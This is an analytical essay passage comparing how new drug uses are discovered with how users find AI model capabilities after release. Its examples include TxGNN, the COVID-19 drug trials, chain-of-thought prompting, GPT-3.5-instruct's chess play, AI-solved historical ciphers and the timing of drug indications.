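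Mechanism matching works only as well as people understand the mechanism. *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011) describes a seven-year search by the drug company GSK for new antibiotics. GSK studied more than 300 bacterial targets and screened its compounds against 70 that bacteria cannot live without. Only 16 of the 70 screens produced hits, and five led to a compound worth developing. Many effective antibiotics work by hitting several proteins at once, so a search for single essential proteins missed many of the targets of antibiotics that doctors already used. A search for new uses of existing drugs can fail for the same reason.

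Sometimes the knowledge needed to find a new use for a drug is already published, but in separate papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". One group of papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and white, tend to have unusually thick blood. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Swanson put the two together and proposed fish oil as a treatment. Software can now look for such connections across millions of papers, although many of those it finds will be coincidences.

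David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a connection of this kind by hand. Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that in 2016 his uncle Michael was given three months to live with angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. Fajgenbaum found a little-noticed 2013 paper reporting high levels of the protein PD-L1 in several patients with this cancer. Michael's tumour also had high levels, which suggested that pembrolizumab might help. This drug, used for other cancers, blocks PD-1, the receptor that PD-L1 binds to. Michael was still free of cancer nine years later, and American cancer guidelines now include the drug for angiosarcoma.

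Fajgenbaum co-founded Every Cure, a charity that looks for new uses of existing drugs, and its annual report naturally features patients who recovered. Still, the case shows that a useful clue can be published three years before anyone acts on it.

### Health records and machine learning

Researchers can also search health records for patients who did unexpectedly well on a drug they were taking for something else, and compare them with similar patients who were not taking it. The main danger is that the two groups differ in some way the records don't show. Records cover only drugs people have already taken, so this search depends on ordinary use even though researchers carry it out centrally.

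Machine-learning programs can combine many kinds of evidence. TxGNN, which Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) describe in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, learned from a network of 123,527 items, including drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms. About eight million links join them, such as a link between a drug and the protein it acts on. The program represents each item as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts the list using the average of its neighbours' lists. Drugs and diseases with related biology therefore end up with related numbers. The program then scores each pair:

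**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where S = Σ (disease number × weight × drug number)**

The sum covers both lists, and the program learns the weights from known treatments. A score near 1 means that the pair resembles a known treatment.

Of the 17,080 diseases in the network, 92% have no approved drug, so the program has no treatments for them to learn from. For each of these, it finds diseases that share genes, symptoms or other links with it, and uses the numbers that represent those diseases, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

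To test this, Huang and colleagues hid every treatment for one group of related diseases at a time, such as heart diseases or cancers, and had the program try to recover them. TxGNN beat the best of eight other methods for all nine groups, by 0.5% to 59%, on a standard measure of how well a method finds real treatments without including many false ones.

Predicting future approvals was harder. The researchers checked ten uses that the FDA approved after the program's data ended, and TxGNN ranked two of the ten drugs in the top 5% of its list. A random list would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so ten approvals are too few to show much. The top 5% also includes nearly 400 of the network's 7,957 candidate drugs, far more than anyone could try on patients with one disease.

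The team also compared the predictions with the records of 1.27 million adults in a New York hospital system. For each pair of drug and disease, they calculated how much more often doctors prescribed the drug to patients with the disease than to other patients. On a logarithmic scale, the program's top suggestions averaged 2.26, compared with 2.92 for approved uses and 1.09 for an average pair. This suggests that the predictions make medical sense. It also means that doctors were already prescribing many of the suggested drugs for those diseases, so some of the predictions repeated what clinicians had already found.

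A plausible prediction can rest on thin evidence. For Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, TxGNN ranked deferasirox first. Huang and colleagues support this prediction by citing research suggesting that the drug removes iron from the liver, but that doesn't show that it removes copper.

### How many candidates succeed

Success stories are a poor guide to how often repurposing works, because they leave out the failures. A Cambridge study followed 834 drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1980 and 2012. Fewer than 2% reached the market in a therapeutic area other than the one where testing began, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Limits of drug repurposing* (2018).

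Companies succeeded about twice as often when they stayed close to a drug's original use. They tried 31% of approved drugs on another disease in the same area of medicine, such as a breast cancer drug on ovarian cancer, and succeeded with 67% of those. They tried 18% on a disease in a different area and succeeded with 33% of those. By these figures, about 21 of every 100 approved drugs gained a further use in the same area, and about six gained one in a different area.

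Rescuing a failed drug was even harder. Companies tried only 16% of their failed drugs on another disease, with a 9% success rate. The successes can still be valuable. Infliximab and etanercept both failed against sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, but became two of the world's best-selling drugs as treatments for rheumatoid arthritis.

The Cambridge figures cover uses that companies chose to pursue and managed to launch, and patents and generic competition influence those choices. They leave out uses that doctors adopt without a new approval. So they are consistent with the many discoveries by clinicians that DeMonaco and colleagues counted for drugs approved in 1998, and we cannot infer from them how many distant uses remain undiscovered.

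AI-led programmes begin with far more candidates. Every Cure's software scores every pairing of about 4,000 drugs with about 18,000 diseases, and its staff then narrow down the results. The annual report gives these totals for the work so far:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible drug–disease pairs | 75 million |
| Pairs assessed by staff | about 8,000 |
| Medical reviews | 99 |
| In-depth reviews | 16 |
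| Endorsed by the scientific council | 11 |
| Active programmes | 9 |

About one in 900 of the assessed pairs became an active programme. These programmes are not yet confirmed treatments, and some of the nine are still in the laboratory. Not all of the ideas are new, and not all came from a computer, since Every Cure also takes suggestions from doctors and patients. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) mentions a match between a cheap generic drug and a common cancer for which small academic studies had already found signs of benefit.

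Even a good predictor produces too many candidates to review. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 of the 75 million pairs is a real treatment, and a program recognises 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 6,000 real treatments and about 750,000 false ones. Every Cure reviews about 1,000 pairs a month, so it would need 63 years to review the whole list. Reviewers can start with the highest scores, but that helps only if the scores are accurate.

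This problem is much smaller for AI capabilities that a tester can confirm with a single successful attempt, so the low yield of drug screens is weak evidence against searching systematically for those capabilities.

Funders have begun to pay for testing, the slower part of the work. RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026) reports that ARPA-H, a US government research agency, will support three years of laboratory and clinical tests. The agency's own description, *MATRIX*, gives a target of at least 30 candidates. In the same month Cures Within Reach (2026), another charity, chose to fund six clinical trials of AI predictions.

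Most results so far concern individual patients. Hall described a child with SHINE syndrome, a rare disorder, who took guanfacine, a generic drug that an NCATS program had suggested. The child's colouring became much neater after treatment. This is encouraging, but a child's colouring can also improve for other reasons.

### Two candidates for Covid-19

Most American Covid-19 trials in the first half of 2020 included at least one repurposed drug, according to Duke-Margolis (2023), a health policy institute. Researchers went on to run thousands of trials of new and old drugs, but *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes that they found few effective treatments for patients in hospital.

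Hydroxychloroquine had looked promising because it stopped SARS-CoV-2 from infecting monkey kidney cells in the laboratory. Later experiments found that it did not protect human lung cells. The FDA authorised emergency use on March 28, 2020, when there was little evidence from patients. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes a trial with only 30 patients, in which 13 of the 15 who received the drug cleared the virus within a week, compared with 14 of the 15 who did not receive it. A French trial with a similar design had given a conflicting result. Patients who cleared the virus also did not always recover.

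RECOVERY, a British trial in 176 hospitals, tested hydroxychloroquine by assigning patients to treatments at random. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 421 of 1,561 patients on the drug (27.0%) died within 28 days, compared with 790 of 3,155 who received usual care (25.0%). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit.

RECOVERY tested dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, in the same way. *Dexamethasone for treating SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that the comparison included 6,425 patients, about a third of whom received the drug. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it, according to *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*. The drug therefore prevented about one death for every eight of these patients treated. Deaths also fell by about a fifth among patients who needed oxygen but not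 a ventilator.

Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 14% of those not given it, so the drug did not help them and may have harmed them. The committee monitoring the trial noticed this pattern in late May, when overall deaths were 14% lower with the drug. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains that the committee wanted complete follow-up before any announcement because the drug seemed to help some patients and harm others. The investigators announced the result on June 16, about three months after the first patients joined.

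A screen can only find drugs that act on what it measures. Dexamethasone suppresses the patient's immune response, which causes much of the damage in severe Covid-19. A screen for drugs that keep the virus out of cells would have missed dexamethasone, however many drugs it tested.

RECOVERY was also unusual in its size. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* combined 28 trials of hydroxychloroquine or the closely related chloroquine, with 10,319 patients in all. RECOVERY and one other trial supplied almost two-thirds of the patients. The other 26 trials averaged about 144 patients each, too few to detect a modest effect on deaths. Many teams tested the same candidate separately when a few large trials could have settled the question and left patients available for trials of other drugs.

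### Who will test the candidates

On May 11, 2026, the FDA asked the public which approved drugs might treat other diseases, especially where no company has a commercial reason to find out (Snow and Richardson, 2026, *Old Drugs, New Tricks*). It grouped the candidates by strength of evidence. Some may already have enough evidence for approval, others have promising reports from patients, and the rest have only laboratory results or computer predictions.

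The agency received 608 comments, which named 132 pairs of drug and disease. Ketamine appeared in 223 of them, partly because a company had urged patients and doctors to write in. Caroline Huang of the FDA told the August meeting that the number of comments would not decide whether a drug had enough evidence.

Janet Woodcock, a former acting head of the FDA who now sits on Every Cure's board, called identifying candidates "the fun part". She was more worried about who would produce the evidence for a new use, who at the FDA would review it, and how it would reach doctors, who rarely read the labels of old generic drugs. A 2020 law lets the FDA order changes to some of those labels, and the agency first did so in June 2026. Woodcock doubted that the FDA's drug reviewers would routinely assemble the evidence themselves.

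## AI capabilities that users found after release

A new AI capability is often easier to confirm than a new drug use, but it can be harder to say what counts as a discovery. Some reported discoveries are only odd behaviour, and others depend on training or tools that someone added after release.

### Odd behaviour, hidden capabilities and new ones

In early 2023 the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that ChatGPT could not repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, and answered "distribute" instead. Language models process text in chunks called tokens. ChatGPT probably failed because the username had its own token but hardly ever appeared in the model's training text. Researchers learned something about how such models work, but the finding gave nobody a new way to use ChatGPT.

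A model may have a capability from the start but show it only with the right prompt, or someone may add the capability later through further training or new software. A developer could in principle find a hidden capability before release, but it can't test the effect of a tool nobody has built yet.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a criterion for telling the two apart, based on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours within this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. The set is limited to what is practical because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, and so could in theory produce almost anything.

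A little mathematics shows why test scores alone can't settle the matter. Many training methods reward good answers while keeping the model close to what it was before. Let p₀ be the probability of an answer before training, R the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the pull towards the original model. The best compromise is then:

**new probability = p₀ × e^(R/β) ÷ Z**

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a right answer earns 1 more point of reward than a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 96%. The original model already had this capability, though it looks new after training. If p₀ were zero, the probability would stay at zero whatever the reward.

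Testers can check whether the original model already had the capability by sampling it many times. In this example, ten attempts would have about a 1% chance of producing at least one right answer, and 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance. A tester who stopped at ten would almost always conclude that training had created the capability.

Some behaviours require many unlikely steps in a row, as in a long calculation or a task that uses several tools. Ordinary sampling rarely gets through all of them, even over many attempts. Li and Liu say that search, tools or outside information can make such behaviours reachable, and they place these cases closer to creation.

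Li and Liu's criterion is limited because what a model can reach depends on the tester's budget, and they offer no single way to measure it. They also wrote about training, but the idea extends easily to prompts, which leave a model's weights unchanged. If a better prompt gets a result without containing the answer, the user has elicited the capability.

### What cheap additions were worth in 2023

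People were improving models after their main training well before the latest systems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning. Since different techniques help with different tests, the team converted each improvement into the extra computation developers would have needed to get the same result by training a bigger model.

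For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's "compute-equivalent gain" was more than 20.

Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and many were worth more than a twentyfold one. Five examples show how the costs varied:

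| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on some benchmarks | about 0.1% | the same |
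| LATS, an agent program that runs a model repeatedly | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The review put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, and 0.01% is $5,000, which a small company or even a keen hobbyist could afford.

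These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their results from other papers, often the ones that introduced the techniques. They had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the overall picture was informative. The gains could also be narrower than those from more training, which tends to help with many things at once. A calculator, for example, helps with sums. One method of teaching models to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests.

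The numbers are for models from 2023 and earlier, so they aren't a guide to today's systems, but they show how far a model could improve after its expensive training was finished. Since nobody can test a model with techniques that don't exist yet, the review suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers would apply protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they currently consider dangerous.

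### Arithmetic in a text adventure

The step-by-step technique in the table is also an early example of field discovery. AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. In 2020 one version ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI's researchers had found poor at simple arithmetic such as multiplication.

According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, players of the game and early users of OpenAI's programming interface got GPT-3 to solve problems it had failed before. They did this in July 2020 by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

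The same page gives a simple model of why this helps. If a problem has n steps and the chance of getting each one right is P, the chance of getting them all right is Pⁿ. With five steps, raising P from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting them all right from 59% to 95%. Branwen also speculates that the written steps serve as a memory. GPT-3 had nowhere else to keep intermediate results, and it rarely wrote them down without prompting because people rarely do so in the text it had learned from.

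Anyone with a calculator could check the answers. Several academic groups later rediscovered the technique, gave it names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought", and measured its effect on standard tests. The evidence that it works is therefore much stronger than the evidence for who found it first. Branwen's page summarises what other people did, and it is not a neutral account of who was first, because Branwen publicised the discovery at the time.

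This case clearly counts as elicitation because the players did not change GPT-3's weights or give away the answer in their dialogue. OpenAI could have found the technique before release just by typing prompts. The game led players to write dialogue, whereas a researcher testing arithmetic would naturally write an exam question.

### Chess from a list of moves

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, and a good club player has a rating of about 1800. Slatton (2023), a programmer, wrote a bot that used GPT-4 to play chess and expected it to reach about 1000, but it lost badly to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead. Slatton tried describing the board in words and asking for step-by-step reasoning, which had worked well for arithmetic, but neither helped.

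On September 18, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continued text rather than holding a conversation. Slatton tried it the same day with a prompt style borrowed from another user. The prompt looked like the published record of a grandmaster chess game, with a short heading and a list of moves, and the model supplied the next move. The model beat the Stockfish engine at a setting rated about 1700 and lost respectably at one rated about 2000, so Slatton estimated its rating at around 1800.

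Other people soon confirmed the result. One had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes connecting the model to a public chess website and playing a few dozen games against it. The model played well even in positions that had never appeared online, so it could not simply have been repeating memorised games.

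Carlini also tested the model on several thousand chess puzzles. It needed the full list of moves that led to a position, so Carlini looked up the game each puzzle came from. For some positions, he then replaced the real moves with a legal but absurd sequence that led to the same position. The model did only half as well on these. Perhaps it was imitating the weak players who would make such moves, or perhaps it lost track of the board. Either way, a tester who used strange games would have underestimated its skill.

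The discovery depended on the choice of model as well as the prompt. Slatton suspected that the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot had made the chess skill harder to access. If so, users recovered it by going back to a model with less of that training. Under Li and Liu's criterion this is elicitation, since users added no training or chess software.

It is less clear that the skill was unintended. OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4's training data included selected chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. This does not prove that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games, but its own rating of about 1800 suggests that it may have. Someone had also added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months before users found the skill, but outsiders could contribute to that collection, so the test may not have come from OpenAI.

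In the thread, Slatton mentions an earlier remark by Boris Power of OpenAI that GPT-4 played at around 1800, with the comment that nothing had been published. So at least one person at the company seems to have known that its models could play chess well. Under DeMonaco and colleagues' rule for mixed cases, chess might count as a central discovery that OpenAI had not announced.

### Historical ciphers

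In the autumn of 2026, users found that general-purpose models could read coded historical messages that people had failed to decipher for decades or centuries. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, deciphered a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. The model produced the deciphered text six hours later, and it described the positions of French and allied troops.

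Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He spent some evenings checking the result and then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

The best-documented solution is to a German army message from July 1941, encrypted with the Enigma machine. Codebreakers had been trying to read it since 2005. Weierud (2026), in *The MVUEH Break*, explains that a user, Carter Leffer, asked GPT-6 Astra to see whether it could break any of the unsolved Enigma messages on Weierud's website. Leffer gave no further direction, and the model did in two days what Weierud thinks would take a person weeks or months.

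Astra selected an 82-letter message and compared it with another from the same day, which a codebreaker had solved in 2017. The solved message contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row. A guessed piece of the original text, which codebreakers call a crib, lets them reject any machine setting that would not produce it. Astra wrote one program to simulate an Enigma machine and another to search for settings that fitted the crib. It eventually found the right settings, even though the available copy of the message contained errors and one of the machine's wheels had moved at an unusual point.

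Weierud, who specialises in these messages, saw at once that the solution was correct. *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* (2026), a website about the solution, describes a further check. The sender had enciphered the message's starting position separately, in a short header. Deciphering the header with the recovered key gave a starting position from which the message could be read. A wrong key would be very unlikely to pass both tests.

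Some findings have weaker outside confirmation. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, a blog post by the pseudonymous prinz (2026), gives a solution to a message from November 27, 1918. According to the deciphered text, an English cruiser had arrived in Sevastopol and an allied squadron would follow on the 26th. The logs of HMS Canterbury record the ship's arrival on November 24 and a squadron's arrival two days later. The post mentions no check by a codebreaking expert, but a wrong solution would be unlikely to match the logs so closely.

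*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports another 2026 case. Jaff, whose company tests models, was closer to an outside evaluator than to an ordinary user. Jaff asked Anthropic's model to find an unsolved cipher and solve it, but to avoid the most famous puzzles and any that could have several plausible answers. The model chose two lines of numbers that the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart had published about 370 years earlier.

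After 44 minutes the model found that the key was Urquhart's own book. Each line of the cipher had 32 numbers, and the book had 32 petitions just before the cipher. Each number in a line pointed to a word in the corresponding petition, and the first letters of those words spelled a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. The same idea, applied to the pages of another of Urquhart's books, solved all but nine letters of a second cipher with 285 numbers. This is good evidence for the rule, because the model found it on one text and it then worked on another.

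Jaff had encouraged the model by telling it to read about its own best results in mathematics and saying a cipher should be easy by comparison. Jaff reports no attempt without this encouragement, so its effect is unknown.

### New skill or old skill

Users probably solved so many ciphers in one autumn because the models had improved, rather than because they had found the right way to ask. In August 2025 a hobbyist on the *Midnight Enigma dev page* (2025) found that ChatGPT could not decode an Enigma message and needed help even with the correct settings. In February 2026 Tomokiyo noted on the blog Cryptiana (2026) that AI had failed on a puzzle that required little more than factoring a 36-digit number. Jaff had also spent months trying other leading models without a verified solution.

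Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, reports a similar change in work on historical documents more generally. He thinks groups of historians using the latest models could now make many advances, and that this was not true even a year earlier.

Older models may also have had the skill. The hobbyist's test was casual, and failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Jaff did not think that other leading models would necessarily fail on Urquhart's cipher. A better test would give an older model the same messages, tools and amount of time that GPT-6 Astra had.

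Unlike a drug, an AI product can change while keeping its name. A doctor who finds a new use for amantadine is using the same molecule that the FDA approved, but a user who finds a new use for ChatGPT may be using a model that is only a few weeks old. If users suddenly discover many new uses, the version that earlier testers tried may have been unable to do those tasks, so the discoveries don't necessarily mean that the testers were careless.

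The cipher cases are also harder to classify than arithmetic or chess. GPT-6 Astra solved the Enigma message by writing and running programs and searching websites. These tools made a result reachable that the model could not have reached without them, which Li and Liu would place closer to creation. But OpenAI supplied the tools and Leffer added only a request, so relative to the product OpenAI was selling, the discovery was elicitation.

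The product is the better comparison for judging tests before release because people can use it from the first day. OpenAI could have given Astra the same public lists of unsolved ciphers and checked the answers in the same way. It would have had to think of trying this, but it would not have needed a million users to find the capability.

### Claims that proved mistaken

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that this was a misrepresentation. His site described a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the announcement.

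GPT-5 had found real solutions to the ten problems by searching a large and difficult literature. That is a useful capability, but Weil had claimed that GPT-5 solved the problems itself. Later models have solved open mathematical problems, so a similar claim about a newer model could well be true. A claim about a capability should therefore name the model and explain how it got the answer.

The same caution applies to ciphers. Church told Live Science that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically accurate text. That is a good argument that the text is right, at least for a long message and strict rules, but it does not show that the model worked out the answer itself rather than finding it somewhere. Weierud is studying the Enigma logs, which show a long series of attempts, but he does not know where Astra found some of the archive references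 it cited. Prinz could say only that he knew of no earlier solution to the 1918 message.

People also make the opposite mistake. Slatton had publicly reported that GPT-4 could not play chess, after seriously trying several kinds of prompt. The result was correct for that setup, but the conclusion was too broad. For dangerous capabilities, this kind of error could be more harmful than Weil's, because experts have a strong reason to challenge an exciting claim, as Bloom did, but few people will spend time trying to overturn a reassuring one.

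### How these users differ from clinicians

Von Hippel's explanation for why doctors discover so many drug uses relies heavily on their knowledge of their patients. The people who solved the ciphers had a different kind of knowledge. Church knew a lot about AI but little about codes or Napoleon. Leffer did not even choose the message. Slatton knew enough chess and programming to judge the games, but the decisive prompt format came from someone else.

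Experts in the subject were still essential. Tomokiyo and Weierud had spent years collecting unsolved messages, and they could tell whether a solution was right. Breen's advice for choosing historical problems also assumes this kind of help. He suggests questions that experts have already identified, that have fully digitised data, and whose answers someone can clearly prove or disprove. In medicine the same doctor often notices the problem, tries the drug and judges the result, but in the cipher cases different people did these jobs.

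This weakens the second premise of the argument from drugs to AI, that users know things testers do not. A developer's staff know at least as much about prompting their model as Church did, and they could have asked Tomokiyo for help. The AI Dungeon players support the premise better, because their way of using GPT-3 led them to something its developers had missed. Users with specialised jobs, such as chemists or tax lawyers, may have knowledge that is much harder for developers to acquire, but none of these cases involves them.

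Motives also differ, since a doctor with a suffering patient needs a treatment that works, while nobody needed to read the 1809 letter. It had been left in an online archive because historians had more important problems to solve. Church described the satisfaction and excitement of seeing the result. A public success can also help a career or a company, especially in the AI business.

These motives encourage people to publish. Publishing is also much quicker than it was for the doctors in the Sermo survey, because an AI user can post a chess game or a decoded letter in a few minutes and get credit the same day. But we know only about the users who published, so these cases don't show how many others kept a discovery to themselves. The excitement may also fade. One codebreaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless", and people may stop announcing solutions once they become routine.

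The largest difference between trying a new use for a drug and trying one for an AI model is the risk and time involved. An off-label prescription can harm the patient, so a doctor needs some reason to think it will help. Jaff's successful attempt took 44 minutes of computer time and put nobody at risk. If it had failed, he could have tried another cipher the same afternoon. Users and developers can therefore test ideas that have only a small chance of working.

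Ciphers and chess are close to a best case for field discovery. Two of the factors multiplied in the first section are whether people recognise a property and whether they report it. A readable message or a won game is easy to recognise, and the person who finds it has good reason to report it. If the model had given slightly better medical advice than anyone expected, or become slightly more persuasive, users might never have noticed.

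### Counting who finds AI capabilities

DeMonaco and colleagues began with all the drugs of one kind that the FDA approved in one year, so they could calculate that clinicians found 57% of the new uses in their study. The AI cases here don't allow a similar figure. They became known because they were surprising, entertaining and easy to check, and none of the accounts compares how many discoveries users and developers made.

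A comparable study would begin with every general-purpose model that a fixed list of developers released in one year, including the unpopular ones. The researchers would use each model's system card and launch announcement to record what the developer had tested or advertised by the day of release. For a set period afterward, they would search scientific papers, forums, social media, shared code and the developers' later publications for reports of anything else the models could do.

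Researchers would have to decide what counts as one AI capability. DeMonaco and colleagues used a reference work, Micromedex, that had already divided drug uses into separate entries. Reading historical ciphers could be one capability or dozens, depending on whether each type of cipher counts. If each type does, GPT-6 Astra's ciphers could affect the AI total as much as thalidomide affected the drug total. The researchers could reduce this problem by grouping similar tasks before looking at who discovered them, and by publishing the results with and without the largest group.

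They would next try to reproduce each capability on the version of the model that the finder had used, making many attempts under several conditions:

- If the model succeeds with an ordinary prompt, nobody had thought to test the capability.
- If it succeeds only with the finder's prompt, the finder elicited it.
- If it needs further training or tools that the developer did not supply, someone created it after release.
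- If the developer's previous model also succeeds, the capability is older than the release.

These tests would be easiest with open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy. For other models, researchers would need developers to keep old versions available.

The researchers would also contact the people who first reported each capability, as DeMonaco and colleagues did, and sort the finders into users, outside evaluators, academic researchers and the developer's own staff. They should ask the developer too because, as the chess case shows, an employee may have known about a capability before any user did. To check this, they would need dated internal records rather than recollections. To compare their figure with the 57% for drugs, they could count mixed cases as central discoveries.

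With 150 independent capabilities, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, similar to the drug study's. Halving that margin would take about 600 capabilities, and probably several years of releases. The researchers could also separate capabilities that a single success can prove from those that need a comparison group, since users may be much better at finding the first kind.

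Finally, a count of published reports would miss capabilities that users found but didn't report. The researchers could send a version of the Sermo survey to a random sample of users, asking whether they had ever got a model to do something useful that they had not seen described, and whom they had told. The researchers could check the answers by asking for the prompts and running them. But people who had found a criminal use would have little reason to reply truthfully.

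## How long discovery takes

The argument from drugs to AI depends on when discoveries are made as well as who makes them, because someone has to learn of a dangerous use before it causes serious harm. A discovery lag is the time from a drug's approval or a model's release to some later event. One discovery can have several lags of very different lengths, depending on which event marks the end.

### Four clocks

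Four clocks can start on the day of approval or release. They stop at:

- first observation, when someone sees the new effect or capability
- first public record, when someone describes it where strangers can learn of it
- confirmation, when a suitable test shows that it is real
- official action, when a regulator approves or restricts a use, or a developer changes its product in response

The history of botulinum toxin (Botox) shows why the dates when a new use is noticed, published and approved must be kept separate. The FDA approved the toxin in 1989 for crossed eyes and blepharospasm (uncontrollable blinking). According to an article in The Hospitalist, Jean Carruthers, an ophthalmologist in Vancouver, had noticed in the mid-1980s that a blepharospasm patient's frown lines softened after the injections, though Von Hippel and colleagues credit the patient with noticing. Carruthers told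 her husband Alastair, a dermatologist who had been trying to smooth forehead wrinkles with fillers. The couple injected their assistant between the eyebrows, then treated 17 more patients and published the results in 1992. The FDA approved this cosmetic use in April 2002.

Someone noticed that the toxin smooths wrinkles before the FDA had approved it for anything, so the observation lag is negative. The 13 years between its first approval and its approval for wrinkles therefore don't measure how long the discovery took. The early observation was possible because researchers had been testing the toxin on people since the late 1970s. For a drug with such a long trial period, the first use in humans would be a better starting point than approval.

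The date of the first public record is also debatable. Carruthers presented the work at a meeting in 1991, but Richard Clark, a plastic surgeon in Sacramento, had published a case in 1989. He had used the toxin to even out a patient's forehead after a facelift paralysed one side of it. The first public record therefore came zero, two or three years after approval, depending on what counts as a public record.

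The same drug had quite different lags as a headache treatment. According to *Botulinum Toxin*, a review of the toxin's use for headaches, the facial surgeon William Binder noticed in about 1990 that some cosmetic patients were having fewer headaches. He published the observation in 2000, and the FDA approved the toxin for chronic migraine in 2010.

| Event | Lag for frown lines | Lag for chronic migraine |
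|---|---|---|
| First observation | several years before approval | about 1 year |
| First public record | 3 years, counting from the 1992 article | about 11 years |
| Confirmation | no later than 13 years | no later than 21 years |
| Official action | 13 years | 21 years |

Confirmation is the hardest event to assign a date to because evidence accumulates gradually. By 2002 researchers had studied the cosmetic use in more than 800 patients, but no single study settled the question. The date of official action varies by country, and Canada approved the cosmetic use a year before the United States did.

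Amantadine was repurposed much faster. The patient noticed its effect on Parkinson's disease after two years, the finding was published after three, and the new use was approved after seven.

### When drugs gain new indications

Most studies of timing measure when a new use was officially approved, because approval dates are easy to find. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues studied 197 drugs that all later faced generic competition, and calculated the chance of a drug gaining a new indication in each year after its approval. That chance peaked above 4% one to two years after approval and fell below 1% by year 15. Sixty-four of the drugs gained new indications, 116 in total.

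The early peak is weak evidence that discovery is quick. Trials take years, so a company that gains a second indication soon after the first was probably testing the second use before the drug went on sale. *Subsequent Indications in Oncology Drugs* (Patterson, Motyka and colleagues, 2024) examined 86 cancer drugs that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2018. The 56 that gained another indication took a median of 2.1 years to do so, and in the fastest quarter the median was 0.7 years. Some of these indications only extended a known treatment. Of the 28 drugs that moved to a different stage in the sequence of treatments, 26 moved earlier, for example from patients whose previous treatment had failed to patients who had not yet been treated.

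Commercial incentives partly explain the later decline. Generic copies typically arrive 12 to 14 years after approval, when patents and other protections run out. A company that proves a new use gets exclusive rights to sell the drug for that use, for three years if the condition is common or seven if it is rare. But these rights are hard to enforce because doctors can prescribe a cheap generic off-label for the same use. Only three of the 116 indications came after generic competition began.

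Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of competition from that of a drug's age. The model predicts 134 new indications, 16% more than the actual number, if competition had always been at least five years away. Even then, a drug's yearly chance of gaining a new indication would have peaked at nearly 4% and fallen to about 1% by year 15. Companies may test the most promising uses first or turn to newer drugs. The model can't show whether old drugs have fewer uses left to find.

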